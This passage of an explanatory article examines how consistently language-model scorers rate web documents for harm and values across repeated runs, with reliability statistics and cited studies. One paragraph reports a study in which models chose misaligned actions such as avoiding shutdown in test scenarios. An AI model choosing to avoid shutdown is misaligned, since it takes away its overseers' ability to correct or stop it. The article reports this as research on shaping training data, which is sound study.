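# Run-to-run consistency of language-model scorers that rate web documents for values

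## How documents are scored for values and what a repeatable score is

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across hundreds of billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Some developers now have a second language model rate those web documents for the values, ethics or harmfulness they show. They use the rating to decide whether to keep, drop or rewrite a document, or add a comment to it.

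The scorer is the language model together with its prompt and settings. The value score it assigns is usually a whole number on a short scale, such as 0 to 5. A run is one independent request for a score. The same page, sent twice to the same model with the same instructions, may get a 2 on the first run and a 3 on the second. If 3 is the threshold for counting a document as harmful, that difference changes what the new model learns from. Run-to-run consistency is the degree to which repeated scores for one document agree.

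### Why developers score documents for values

Safety training traditionally comes after pretraining, when developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for starting earlier, which is that late safety training can stay shallow, so that a manipulated prompt or further fine-tuning on harmless tasks breaks it.

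There is also direct evidence that the content of pretraining documents shapes a model's later behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then gave each model scenarios in which it was an AI assistant choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered that to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training tokens, lowered it to 9%. The differences between the models narrowed after post-training but did not disappear. These results support sorting documents by content, but they don't show how well a language model can do the sorting, because Tice and colleagues found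 the AI-related documents with a keyword blocklist.

### From rubric to cutoff

In most value-scoring pipelines, a large model labels a sample of documents, developers train a small classifier on those labels, and they apply a threshold to the classifier's scores across the whole corpus. Developers first used this method for educational quality, and *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) traces it to FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for teaching value. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied it to harm.

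Their pipeline starts with a rubric, the written instructions that define each of the six score levels. A 0 means the text is fit for any audience, including children. A 1 allows mild profanity, a 3 covers stereotypes about social groups or brief mentions of self-harm and weapons, a 4 covers slurs, extremist beliefs or detailed references to illegal activity, and a 5 covers hate speech, violent threats or instructions for causing harm. The scorer must assign the highest level that applies anywhere in the text rather than add up points, so one sentence can determine the score of a long page.

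Rubrics vary a lot in how precisely they define the boundaries between levels. Idahl and colleagues' rubric is about 8,000 words long and covers 18 document properties, including content safety. It includes worked examples and rules for choosing between neighbouring categories. Maini and colleagues' harm rubric fits on about a page, and the scorer has to decide what counts as mild in a phrase like "mild financial, legal, or medical advice".

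The prompt combines the rubric, one worked example, the document and instructions to output a score followed by a short reason, such as "hate speech". Maini and colleagues sent it to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for a subset of FineWeb, a large public collection of cleaned web pages. They describe one score and one reason per document. They don't report scoring any document twice, the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token) or how consistent GPT-4o-mini's scores are across runs. They also held back some of these labels as ground truth for comparing classifiers. Any run-to-run variation in the labels would therefore lower the measured accuracy of every classifier, including a perfect one.

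Large models cost too much to read every page of a corpus, so the next step is a cheaper scorer. Maini and colleagues used both Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open language model given the same prompt, and an embedding classifier, which converts a text into a list of numbers and maps that list to one of the six levels. They trained the classifier on labelled FineWeb pages mixed with toxic text from other sources. Because most web pages score 0, they weighted errors on unsafe examples more heavily in training, by a factor of 100 for the larger classifiers. The embedding classifier reads long documents in chunks and keeps the highest chunk score, and the pipeline then keeps the higher of the two scorers' results. A document therefore gets several readings, but they come from different scorers or cover different passages, so none repeats another. Taking the maximum catches more harmful text, but it also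 lets a single reading that is too high set the final score.

The last element is the cutoff, the score at which a document's treatment changes. The obvious policy, keeping only documents that score 0, backfired in tests by Maini and colleagues. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered data and 43.8% for one trained only on documents scoring 0. Treating the levels differently worked better. Rewriting documents at levels 1 to 3 in an educational style lowered the rate to 33.6%. Turning documents at levels 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons built from those dialogues lowered it to 20.0%. A pipeline of this sort has two cutoffs, between 0 and 1 and between 3 and 4, and a one-point change in score across either one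 changes how a document is treated.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the Safety Pretraining team's released classifier at a much larger scale, on about 1.15 trillion tokens from Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The classifier put 77.4% of the distinct documents at level 0, 9.7% at level 1, 8.2% at level 2, 2.7% at level 3, and 1.0% each at levels 4 and 5. Level 3 and above counted as harmful, which covered 4.7% of the documents. The corpus repeats its better documents two to seven times. Minder and colleagues scored each distinct document in a file once and copied the score to its duplicates, so one wrong score could recur up to seven times in training.

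Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and had a language model, working from a written constitution of values, insert into each one a short first-person reflection on the text up to that point. They drew a training corpus of 500 billion tokens from the pool and annotated every document in it that scored 3 or above, plus a random set of lower-scoring documents with the same total number of tokens. That came to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. A document at level 3 was certain to get a reflection, while, going by the token counts, one at level 2 had about a 6% chance. In moral dilemmas involving AI risk, their larger model trained this way chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than one trained without reflections.

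Other pipelines score a different unit of text or use a different kind of scorer. Li and colleagues split documents into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety model marks each segment safe or unsafe. Idahl and colleagues replace the embedding classifier with a 4-billion-parameter language model that writes out all 18 labels. They ran it over roughly 500 million documents in about three and a half hours on 3,936 GPUs. At that speed, generative models can score whole corpora directly, and any randomness in how they generate text then affects the scores that decide how each document is treated.

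### A stable score plus error

The tools for measuring consistency come from educational and psychological testing, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, adapts them to AI. The starting point is a simple model of a score:

$$X_{dr} = T_d + E_{dr}$$

Here $X_{dr}$ is the score of document $d$ in run $r$. $T_d$ is the document's stable score, the average it would get over infinitely many runs under the same conditions. $E_{dr}$ is the error in that run, which averages to zero over those runs. Testing theorists call $T_d$ the "true score", although nothing in the definition makes it correct. If the errors are unrelated to the stable scores, the variance of all the scores is the sum of $\sigma_T^2$, the variance of the stable scores across documents, and $\sigma_E^2$, the variance of the errors.

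The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total that comes from real differences:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

It equals 1 when every document gets the same score each time, and 0 when the differences between documents are nothing but error. With $k$ runs per document, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ICC}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

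where $MS_W$ is the average variance among the runs of a single document and $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the documents' mean scores.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses the same information in points on the scale:

$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$$

with $\sigma_X$ the standard deviation of all scores. Under the simple model it equals $\sigma_E$, the typical size of the error in one run. About 95% of single scores should fall within two SEMs of the document's stable score, if the errors follow a bell curve.

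Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, such as two runs over the same documents, and corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of documents with identical labels in both runs. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the share that would match if each run assigned labels at random while keeping its own label proportions. Plain kappa counts a 1 against a 2 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Idahl and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa for their ordered scales, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance. Kappa is also an estimate, and Minder and colleagues saw it vary by about 0.13 between runs of one unchanged judge prompt.

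Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of runs:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same document, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores paired at random from the whole set. The analyst can measure disagreement as match or mismatch, or as a squared distance. Alpha can still be computed when some requests fail and leave scores missing. The missing scores may not be random, though. Idahl and colleagues found that the content filters of commercial models sometimes rejected problematic documents, which are the most important ones to score for harm.

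### Five documents, three runs

The scores below are invented for illustration. They use a 0 to 5 harm scale with a cutoff at 3.

| Document | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Runs at 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 of 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 3 of 3 |

No document's score varies by more than one point. $MS_B$ is 10.93 and $MS_W$ is 0.27, so the ICC is (10.93 − 0.27) / (10.93 + 2 × 0.27), or 0.93. The SEM is 0.52 points. Two SEMs are about one point, so a single score of 3 is compatible with a stable score anywhere from 2 to 4.

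The scores in the same table look much less consistent under plain kappa. Runs 1 and 2 match exactly only on A and D, so $p_o$ is 0.40. With a chance agreement of 0.16, plain kappa is 0.29. Quadratic weighting raises it to 0.90 because all the mismatches are small. Krippendorff's alpha over all three runs is 0.39 when it counts only exact matches and 0.92 with squared distances. Calling a scorer "reliable" therefore means little without naming the statistic.

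A good ICC also doesn't guarantee that a document will fall on the same side of the cutoff in every run. Document C counts as harmful in one run out of three. Document B's scores vary just as much, but its treatment never changes because they stay well below 3.

The ICC also depends on the mix of documents. Scores in the invented sample are spread evenly over the scale, while most real web pages score near the bottom. The level shares that Minder and colleagues report have a variance of about 0.89, compared with 3.8 in the invented sample. With the same run-to-run error variance of 0.27, the ICC would fall from 0.93 in the invented sample to about 0.70 in their corpus, even though the scorer is no noisier. The error probably also differs by level. Document A's score never changes in the table, and the scores of plainly harmless pages may seldom change in a real corpus. The average SEM would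 then understate the error on borderline documents.

Raw agreement overstates consistency when few documents are flagged. Two scorers that each flagged a random 4.7% of documents, the harmful share in the Dolma 3 pool, would agree on about 91% of all documents because both would leave most unflagged. After correcting for this chance agreement, 95% agreement at the cutoff corresponds to a kappa of only 0.44.

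### Repeatable and wrong

None of these statistics shows whether a score is correct. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Likewise, a scorer with a fixed bias has a small $E_{dr}$ and can have an ICC close to 1, even though its $T_d$ is wrong.

Synthetic Persona Pretraining uses an embedding classifier, which draws no random tokens. With fixed weights and a fixed text, it should return the same level every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so running it again would flag the same pages, including those flagged by mistake. Minder and colleagues checked its accuracy by having Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents at level 5, Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and put 61% at level 0 or 1. It also lowered the scores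 of 85% of the level 3 documents and 98% of those at level 4. Typical false positives were domain registration records, chemical safety sheets, search-engine spam and source code.

Part of the explanation is that truly harmful pages are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms among harmless pages produces a flagged set that is mostly false alarms. Maini and colleagues also gave unsafe examples a heavy weight in training, to miss as little harm as possible, and this adds to the false alarms. The audit's reference is itself a model's judgement, and the audit covered only documents at 3 or above, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful pages the classifier missed. Still, run-to-run noise in Claude's scores could hardly explain corrections so large and so nearly all in one direction. Minder and colleagues accepted the false alarms because, in their use, each one leads only to a needless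 reflection on a harmless page, but a developer who deleted everything at 3 or above would lose those pages.

Generative scorers can be biased in the same way. Maini and colleagues found that Meta's small open LLaMA models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One gave a 4 to a cheerful article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Averaging a hundred runs of such a scorer would give a precise but wrong score. Averaging helps when a scorer is right on average but varies from run to run.

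### What can change between two scorings

The simple model holds scoring conditions fixed, but five things can differ when a scorer rates a document again. The first averages out over repeated runs, while the other four can change the stable score.

- The random draw. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. If it gives "2" a probability of 55% and "3" a probability of 40% (invented figures), two identical requests can easily return different scores. The output format that Maini and colleagues used puts the score before the reason, so a model that writes nothing else first settles the score in one such pick.
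- The temperature. A higher setting evens out the probabilities and gives unlikely scores more of a chance, while at zero the model picks the most probable token.
- The text shown. One pipeline reads a whole page, another reads chunks, another reads 100 words at a time. Where the highest applicable level sets the score, cutting off the one offending paragraph can lower it by several points.
- The document's place in the prompt. It may come before or after the rubric, or share a prompt with other documents. The full annotation prompt for propella-1 takes up about 14,000 tokens, longer than many of the web pages it accompanies.
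- The model version. A provider can update the model behind an unchanged name, and a developer can switch to a newer one. Published descriptions do not always pin the model down: the abstract of *Safety Pretraining* has GPT-4 as the labeller, and the method section has GPT-4o-mini.

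## The case for scoring each document once

Repeated runs average out only one of the five things that can differ between two scorings, the random draw. The case for scoring once is that the draw has too little effect to justify paying for more runs. A good scorer usually gives the same score on a second run. That run costs as much as the first, and the money could instead go toward labeling another document or using a better scorer. When the scores are only used to train a classifier, training averages out much of the random error.

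### Scores that barely move

The most favourable figures come from customer surveys. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read baseball fans' comments about a day at the ballpark and estimate the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given it. They ran the same prompt three times over 11,020 short responses, typically about 350 characters long. Any two runs gave the same rating 87% of the time and came within one point of each other 99.9% of the time, with a correlation of 0.992. All three runs matched on 80.9% of the responses. Hong and colleagues conclude that a single run is enough.

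Their results support using a single run more strongly than the agreement rate alone suggests. Since nearly every difference was a single point, the run-to-run noise in one rating is typically about 0.26 points. The ratings differed from the fans' own by 1.29 points on average and were mostly too low. The mean squared error is therefore at least 1.29 squared, or 1.66, and run-to-run noise contributes about 0.07 of that. Averaging over any number of runs would cut the squared error by about 4% at most. For example, one fan gave the day a 10 but complained about paying $40 for parking, and the model rated it 5 in all three runs.

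The study covers one model at an unreported temperature, and Hong and colleagues work for the company whose platform they used. But a test at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, supports the same conclusion. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) used 900 conversations in which high school students explained a mathematics answer to an AI assistant. Models scored each conversation on two or three yes/no criteria, 2,100 scores in all, and Frohn compared these with the majority view of three human raters. Four models scored everything up to seven times at a temperature of 1.

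| Model | Agreement between seven runs (Fleiss' kappa) | Agreement with humans, one run (Cohen's kappa) | Agreement with humans, majority of seven (Cohen's kappa) | Cost of 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.761 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.767 | $0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.714 | $3.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.720 | $0.67 |

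Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two sets of labels. Across groups of three, five and seven runs, it ranged from 0.886 to 0.969. Chance agreement on a yes/no scale is at least 50%, so two runs of the least consistent model disagreed on at most about 6% of scores, and two runs of the most consistent model disagreed on less than 2%. Taking the majority vote of seven runs raised agreement with humans by about 0.01, and Frohn found no statistically significant gain in accuracy. Frohn argues that the runs agree too closely for a vote to add much.

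The two models whose scores were most consistent between runs matched the human raters least. Most of their errors recurred from run to run, and voting across runs can't remove those. Frohn also cites a similar result from *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (Xue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), where taking five votes from one model improved agreement by less than 1% on short answers graded on scales of two to four points.

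It is uncertain how far this result carries over to web documents, because the conversations in Frohn's study averaged about 20 words and each criterion needed only a yes or no. A long page and a six-level rubric probably leave more room for the score to vary. Repeatability was also much lower in some studies of other tasks.

Repeatability also depends on the prompt. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, judge 100 answers to factual questions as true or false. When the prompt asked for an explanation along with the verdict, every verdict stayed the same over five repeats at temperature zero. Without the explanation, 13% of verdicts changed between repeats, and the kappa with human judgements fell from 0.95 to 0.72. A developer who drops the explanation to save on output tokens could lose the repeatability that made one run look sufficient.

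### What else the budget could buy

Idahl and colleagues annotated 500 million documents. At GPT-5.4 Nano's price in the table, one pass over that many documents would cost about $135,000, and seven passes about $945,000. These figures are rough because they assume prompts of about 1,000 tokens and no bulk discount.

One alternative to scoring a document repeatedly is to score it once with a better scorer. Seven Nano votes cost $1.89 per 1,000 scores and reach a kappa of 0.761 with humans. For $1.91, Frohn got 0.771 from a single call to Gemini 3 Flash Preview with more reasoning before the answer. A single call to the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.794 for $3.88. Seven votes from GPT-5.4 would cost $22.54 and reach 0.714.

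The other alternative is to label more documents. A developer training a classifier with 12,000 labels, the budget used in *Clean or Annotate* (2021), can label 12,000 documents once or 4,000 documents three times. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) worked out when labelling each document once is better. Its labellers were human crowdworkers, but the argument applies to any labeller that makes random mistakes.

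Suppose there are two classes and every label is wrong with probability $\rho$. For a fixed total number of labels, with $r$ labels per example, their upper bound on the classifier's extra error (its error beyond that of the best classifier of its kind) grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1 - 2\beta_r}$$

Here $\beta_r$ is the average weight that training puts on the wrong class after combining the $r$ labels. With one label it equals $2\rho(1-\rho)$. Raising $r$ increases the numerator, because the same budget covers fewer examples, but it reduces $\beta_r$, because the combined label is more reliable.

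Whether single or repeated labels are better depends on how accurate the labels are. If 90% are correct, the expression is lower with one label per example (1.56) than with three (1.93), so single labels are better. If only 70% are correct, it is lower with three (4.67) than with one (6.25), so repeated labels are better. Khetan and colleagues put the threshold above which single labels are better at 82.5%.

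Their image-classification experiments favoured single labels even more strongly. Labelling each image once gave the best classifier with a budget of 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet, and with 35,000 real crowdworker labels on another image collection. The same was true on a third, smaller collection, even when four in five simulated workers answered at random. All these results relied on a training algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the classifier. With a standard algorithm on the smaller collection, five labels per image gave a better classifier than one.

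A classifier can cope with noisy labels because it learns from many similar documents at once. If the scorer gives a 2 to 600 of 1,000 near-identical forum posts and a 3 to the other 400, a classifier trained to minimise squared error will predict about 2.4 for all of them. Averaging many runs on one post would give roughly the same score.

This smoothing works only on errors that vary from one similar document to the next. The theory of Khetan and colleagues assumes that every item in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled, and language models don't meet that assumption. If a scorer mislabels most chemical safety sheets as dangerous instructions, the classifier will learn to flag chemical safety sheets. Repeated runs wouldn't help, since they would make the same mistake. But difficulty also varies between documents, and single labels on ambiguous pages may well fall below the 82.5% threshold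 even if the scorer is far above it overall. In that case, a developer could score only the ambiguous pages more than once.

The budget argument also weakens once more training examples stop helping. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of labels for finding objects in images, found that one dataset soon reached that point. Little is then lost by labeling the same images again instead of new ones, although making good use of the repeated labels took a training method built for several labels per image. The smoothing argument doesn't apply when a language model scores the whole corpus directly, as in propella-1, with no classifier in between.

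### Raw agreement on a skewed scale

An agreement rate of 87% means less on web pages than on fan surveys. The fans' ratings were spread over much of the scale, so two sets of ratings with that spread would match by chance only about 18% of the time. Corrected for chance, 87% agreement is a kappa of about 0.84.

Harm scores bunch at the bottom. With the level shares that Minder and colleagues found in the Dolma 3 pool, chance agreement, the sum of the squared shares, is much higher:

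$$p_e = 0.774^2 + 0.097^2 + 0.082^2 + 0.027^2 + 0.010^2 + 0.010^2 \approx 0.62$$

The same 87% agreement would then give

$$\kappa = \frac{0.87 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.66$$

This calculation is an illustration that takes the agreement rate from one study and the score distribution from another. Nobody measured the 87% agreement rate on these documents. The real rate could well be higher because so many web pages are plainly harmless, but it would have to be about 94% to match the kappa of 0.84.

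The disagreements would also fall on the pages that matter most. If pages at level 0 never changed, the 13% of pages with different scores would all come from the 22.6% at level 1 or above, so more than half of the pages at those levels would get a different score on the second run.

Badshah and Sajjad saw the same effect among three human annotators who marked answers as correct or incorrect. On one set of questions, where about 60% of the answers were correct, all three agreed 92% of the time and their kappa was 0.889. On another, where 94% were correct, they agreed 90% of the time, but their kappa was 0.456.

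### Stable totals and changed scores

Some evidence for scoring each document once is that average results can stay nearly the same when the temperature changes. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of the plans that AI agents make for using software tools. A judge gives each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, and "alignment" is how close these grades are, on average, to those of a rule-based program. One judge, Qwen3-32B, graded about 3,770 plans at each of three difficulty levels, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. At each difficulty level, its alignment varied by at most 0.6 points across the temperatures. On plans of medium difficulty, it was 93.5%, 93.4% and 92.9%. A second judge's alignment, measured on another model's plans, varied by at most 0.25 points.

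Verma and colleagues conclude that the judge is "insensitive to sampling stochasticity" (the random draw) and that differences in temperature are unlikely to distort their comparisons between judges. The second conclusion is sound because those comparisons use the same kind of average. The data don't fully support the first, because an average can stay the same while many of the individual scores change.

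In an invented example, a scorer marks ten pages as harmful or harmless. It gets only pages 9 and 10 wrong in the first run, and only pages 1 and 2 wrong in the second. Both runs are 80% correct, but four of the ten labels differ between them.

Two runs of a yes/no scorer can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree on a share of documents up to twice the error rate. If each run is right 93% of the time, the two can disagree on up to 14% of documents.

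Random flips mostly offset each other in a large sample, so such cancelling doesn't require a coincidence. If a tenth of 3,770 yes/no verdicts flipped at random, with each flip as likely to correct an error as to introduce one, the total would typically move by only about half a percentage point. A 0.6-point change could therefore come from very few changed verdicts or from hundreds. The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Frohn are better evidence of how often verdicts change because they compared the runs item by item.

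### Where one run is enough

If a model gives the score "0" a probability of 99%, two runs will both return it 98% of the time. If it gives 55% to "2" and 40% to "3", as in the earlier example, two runs will match less than half the time. One run is therefore safe for a clear document, such as a recipe or a bus timetable, but much less safe for a page between two levels, especially when a cutoff lies between them.

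Coarser scales reduce disagreement between runs because they have fewer boundaries for a score to cross. Nearly all the changes that Hong and colleagues saw were of one point on an eleven-level scale, which has ten steps between levels. If those changes were spread evenly over the ten steps, merging the levels into three bands would cut disagreement between two runs from 13% to about 2.6%, because only two of the steps would cross a band boundary. However, the scores would no longer distinguish between documents in the same band.

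For conclusions about large groups, such as the average harm score of a web crawl, scoring once is the best use of a fixed budget as long as unscored documents remain. If a developer can afford $B$ runs in total and scores each randomly chosen document $k$ times, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}{B}$$

with $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ the stable-score and error variances from before. The result is smallest at $k = 1$, however noisy the scorer. Take the spread of scores in the Dolma 3 pool, a variance of 0.89, and suppose that 0.27 of it is run noise, as in the invented table of five documents. With 3,000 runs, scoring 3,000 documents once gives a standard error of 0.017 points, against 0.027 for scoring 1,000 documents three times.

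A developer who scores everything once still needs to score a small sample twice to measure how much of the spread in scores is noise. That sample should include plenty of pages from the higher levels. In a random sample, more than three-quarters of the pages would probably score 0, and those pages would provide little information about noise in the higher scores.

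## The case for scoring each document several times

If the two scores in such a sample often differ, a single score is an unreliable rating of a document. On this view, each score is one draw from the scorer's distribution over the levels of the scale, and a developer should estimate the centre of that distribution with the mean, median or majority vote of several runs.

### Repeated labels closest to value scoring

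The nearest evidence comes from Kimi K2.5, the large open model that Minder and colleagues used to judge their reflections. It graded each reflection from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution and tone. A reflection passed if its grades averaged at least 4 and were all above 2. Six of the paper's authors wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections, and the team revised the judge's prompt about 50 times to bring its verdicts closer to those reviews.

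Kappa between the judge and the reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, but runs of one unchanged prompt differed by about 0.13, more than two-thirds of that gain. At the reported 80% agreement, a difference of 0.13 is a net change of about six verdicts in a hundred. The pass rule also magnifies small differences: a reflection with four grades of 4 passes but fails if one drops to 3. Minder and colleagues responded by testing one prompt change at a time and ignoring small movements in kappa.

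That judge graded short reflections on documents, not the documents themselves. No published study seems to measure how often a model repeats its own moral-foundation, Schwartz-value or ethics labels on the same texts. Moral foundations and Schwartz values are psychological schemes for sorting moral concerns and personal values, respectively. Researchers usually compare such labels with human ones. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for example, reports that a model's value labels for posts on X were closer to the human consensus than a typical annotator's.

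Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) came close to running the missing test in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 16,123 Reddit comments for moral foundations, but they repeated only the sentiment labels for tweets in eight African languages. Two runs a day apart agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.93 to 0.99. That result may not hold for moral labels, on which the model was less accurate. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect labeller, was only 0.13 for proportionality and 0.14 for purity.

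Run-to-run agreement on other interpretive labels varies widely. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) had a Llama model label 1,000 texts for empathy twice, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.99. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o labelled texts for distorted patterns of thinking five times. Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 for the most consistent configuration and 0.52 for the least.

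Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had three models divide Sumerian myths into segments and assign each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". Across ten runs per model, kappa for the labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.85. The models received only the names of the functions, without definitions, whereas the empathy study attributes its high agreement to a prompt with explicit instructions. The two studies also used different models and texts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The comparison does suggest that a value scorer with a loosely worded rubric could be far less repeatable than the sentiment and empathy results imply.

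### Three judges, three runs

Larger repeat tests exist for models that judge other models' writing. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the models marked news summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with the original article. In another, they compared two chatbots' conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie.

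| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

For a yes/no label, an alpha of 0.33 means two runs disagree on up to a third of the items, and an alpha of 0.79 means they disagree on up to about a tenth. Verdicts were less consistent on the conversation task, where even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

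The accuracy columns show balanced accuracy against human labels, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones. Guessing would score 50%. A majority vote of three runs improved on the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek and Qwen, it also beat the best of the three runs. These gains are larger than the one Frohn found from seven votes, as one would expect, because these judges' runs agree less. Llama's verdicts varied most between runs, but its accuracy after voting was still only 61.4%, so most of its errors must have come from something other than random variation.

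Switching sampling off gave one fixed verdict per summary, but it was slightly less accurate than an average single run and clearly less accurate than the majority vote. This may be because a model that reasons before answering then follows only one chain of reasoning, and the most probable chain may not lead to the verdict that most chains would reach.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, argue that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the draws, makes a result reproducible but still gives only one draw. They had three models choose the best of five answers to each question in a reasoning set, and repeated this 100 times with different seeds. Agreement among the three models ranged from 0.17 to 1.00. Half of the values fell between 0.40 and 0.47, so most seeds would have given a representative result, but a developer who uses only one seed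 can't tell whether its result is representative.

### Fifty trials per question

Three runs are enough to detect noise but too few to describe the distribution for any one item. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges, at a temperature of 1, on 29 questions with two good answers each. For each question, each judge compared the two answers 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

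Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of trials that depart from a question's most common verdict:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the verdicts for each answer and for a tie, and $N$ is the number of trials. The mean flip rate was 13.6%. On a question with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two single runs disagree 24% of the time. Some of the flips may come from the order of the two answers rather than run noise, because Yagubyan changed that order at random between trials.

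Flip rates varied widely around the average. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had a flip rate above 20%, and one reached 56%. On the two ethics questions in the set, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a mean flip rate of 27%. Two questions are too few to show how models handle ethical material in general.

Yagubyan then drew smaller groups of trials from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, and it took three trials to reach 90% and eleven to reach 95%. Eleven were needed because the flips were concentrated on questions where the judge was almost evenly split. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, three trials would have reached about 95%. The 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more needed 15 trials to reach 90% and did not reach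 95% even with 50. The other 14 reached 95% with three trials.

These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong. They also come from choices between two answers that Yagubyan picked because they were close in quality. Many cases are easier for a scorer that rates web pages one at a time, so eleven is not a general rule for value scoring.

The separate 1-to-10 scores are closer to value scores. Their ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so run noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance. Yagubyan also reports that noise made up 44.7% of the variance across both judges and calls this consistent with the ICCs, but the combined share should lie between 23% and 42% if both calculations split the variance in the same way.

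The two results probably differ because the calculations group the scores differently. The ICC treats each answer as a separate item, while the combined calculation divides the variance into differences between questions and differences within them. If one answer to a question reliably gets a 9 and the other a 10, the combined calculation can count that stable difference as noise. Stable differences between the two judges could have the same effect. The ICCs are therefore the better measure of run-to-run noise. Yagubyan's standard deviation of 0.60 points for a single score comes from the combined calculation, so it is probably somewhat too high.

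### How much averaging helps

In the simple model of a stable score plus error, averaging $k$ runs leaves the stable score unchanged. If the errors are independent from run to run, they partly cancel, and their variance falls from $\sigma_E^2$ to $\sigma_E^2/k$. The ICC of the average is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/k}$$

Let $r$ be the ICC of a single run. By definition, $\sigma_T^2$ is $r$ times the total variance of single scores, and $\sigma_E^2$ is $1 - r$ times it. Substituting these and multiplying the top and bottom by $k$ gives

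$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

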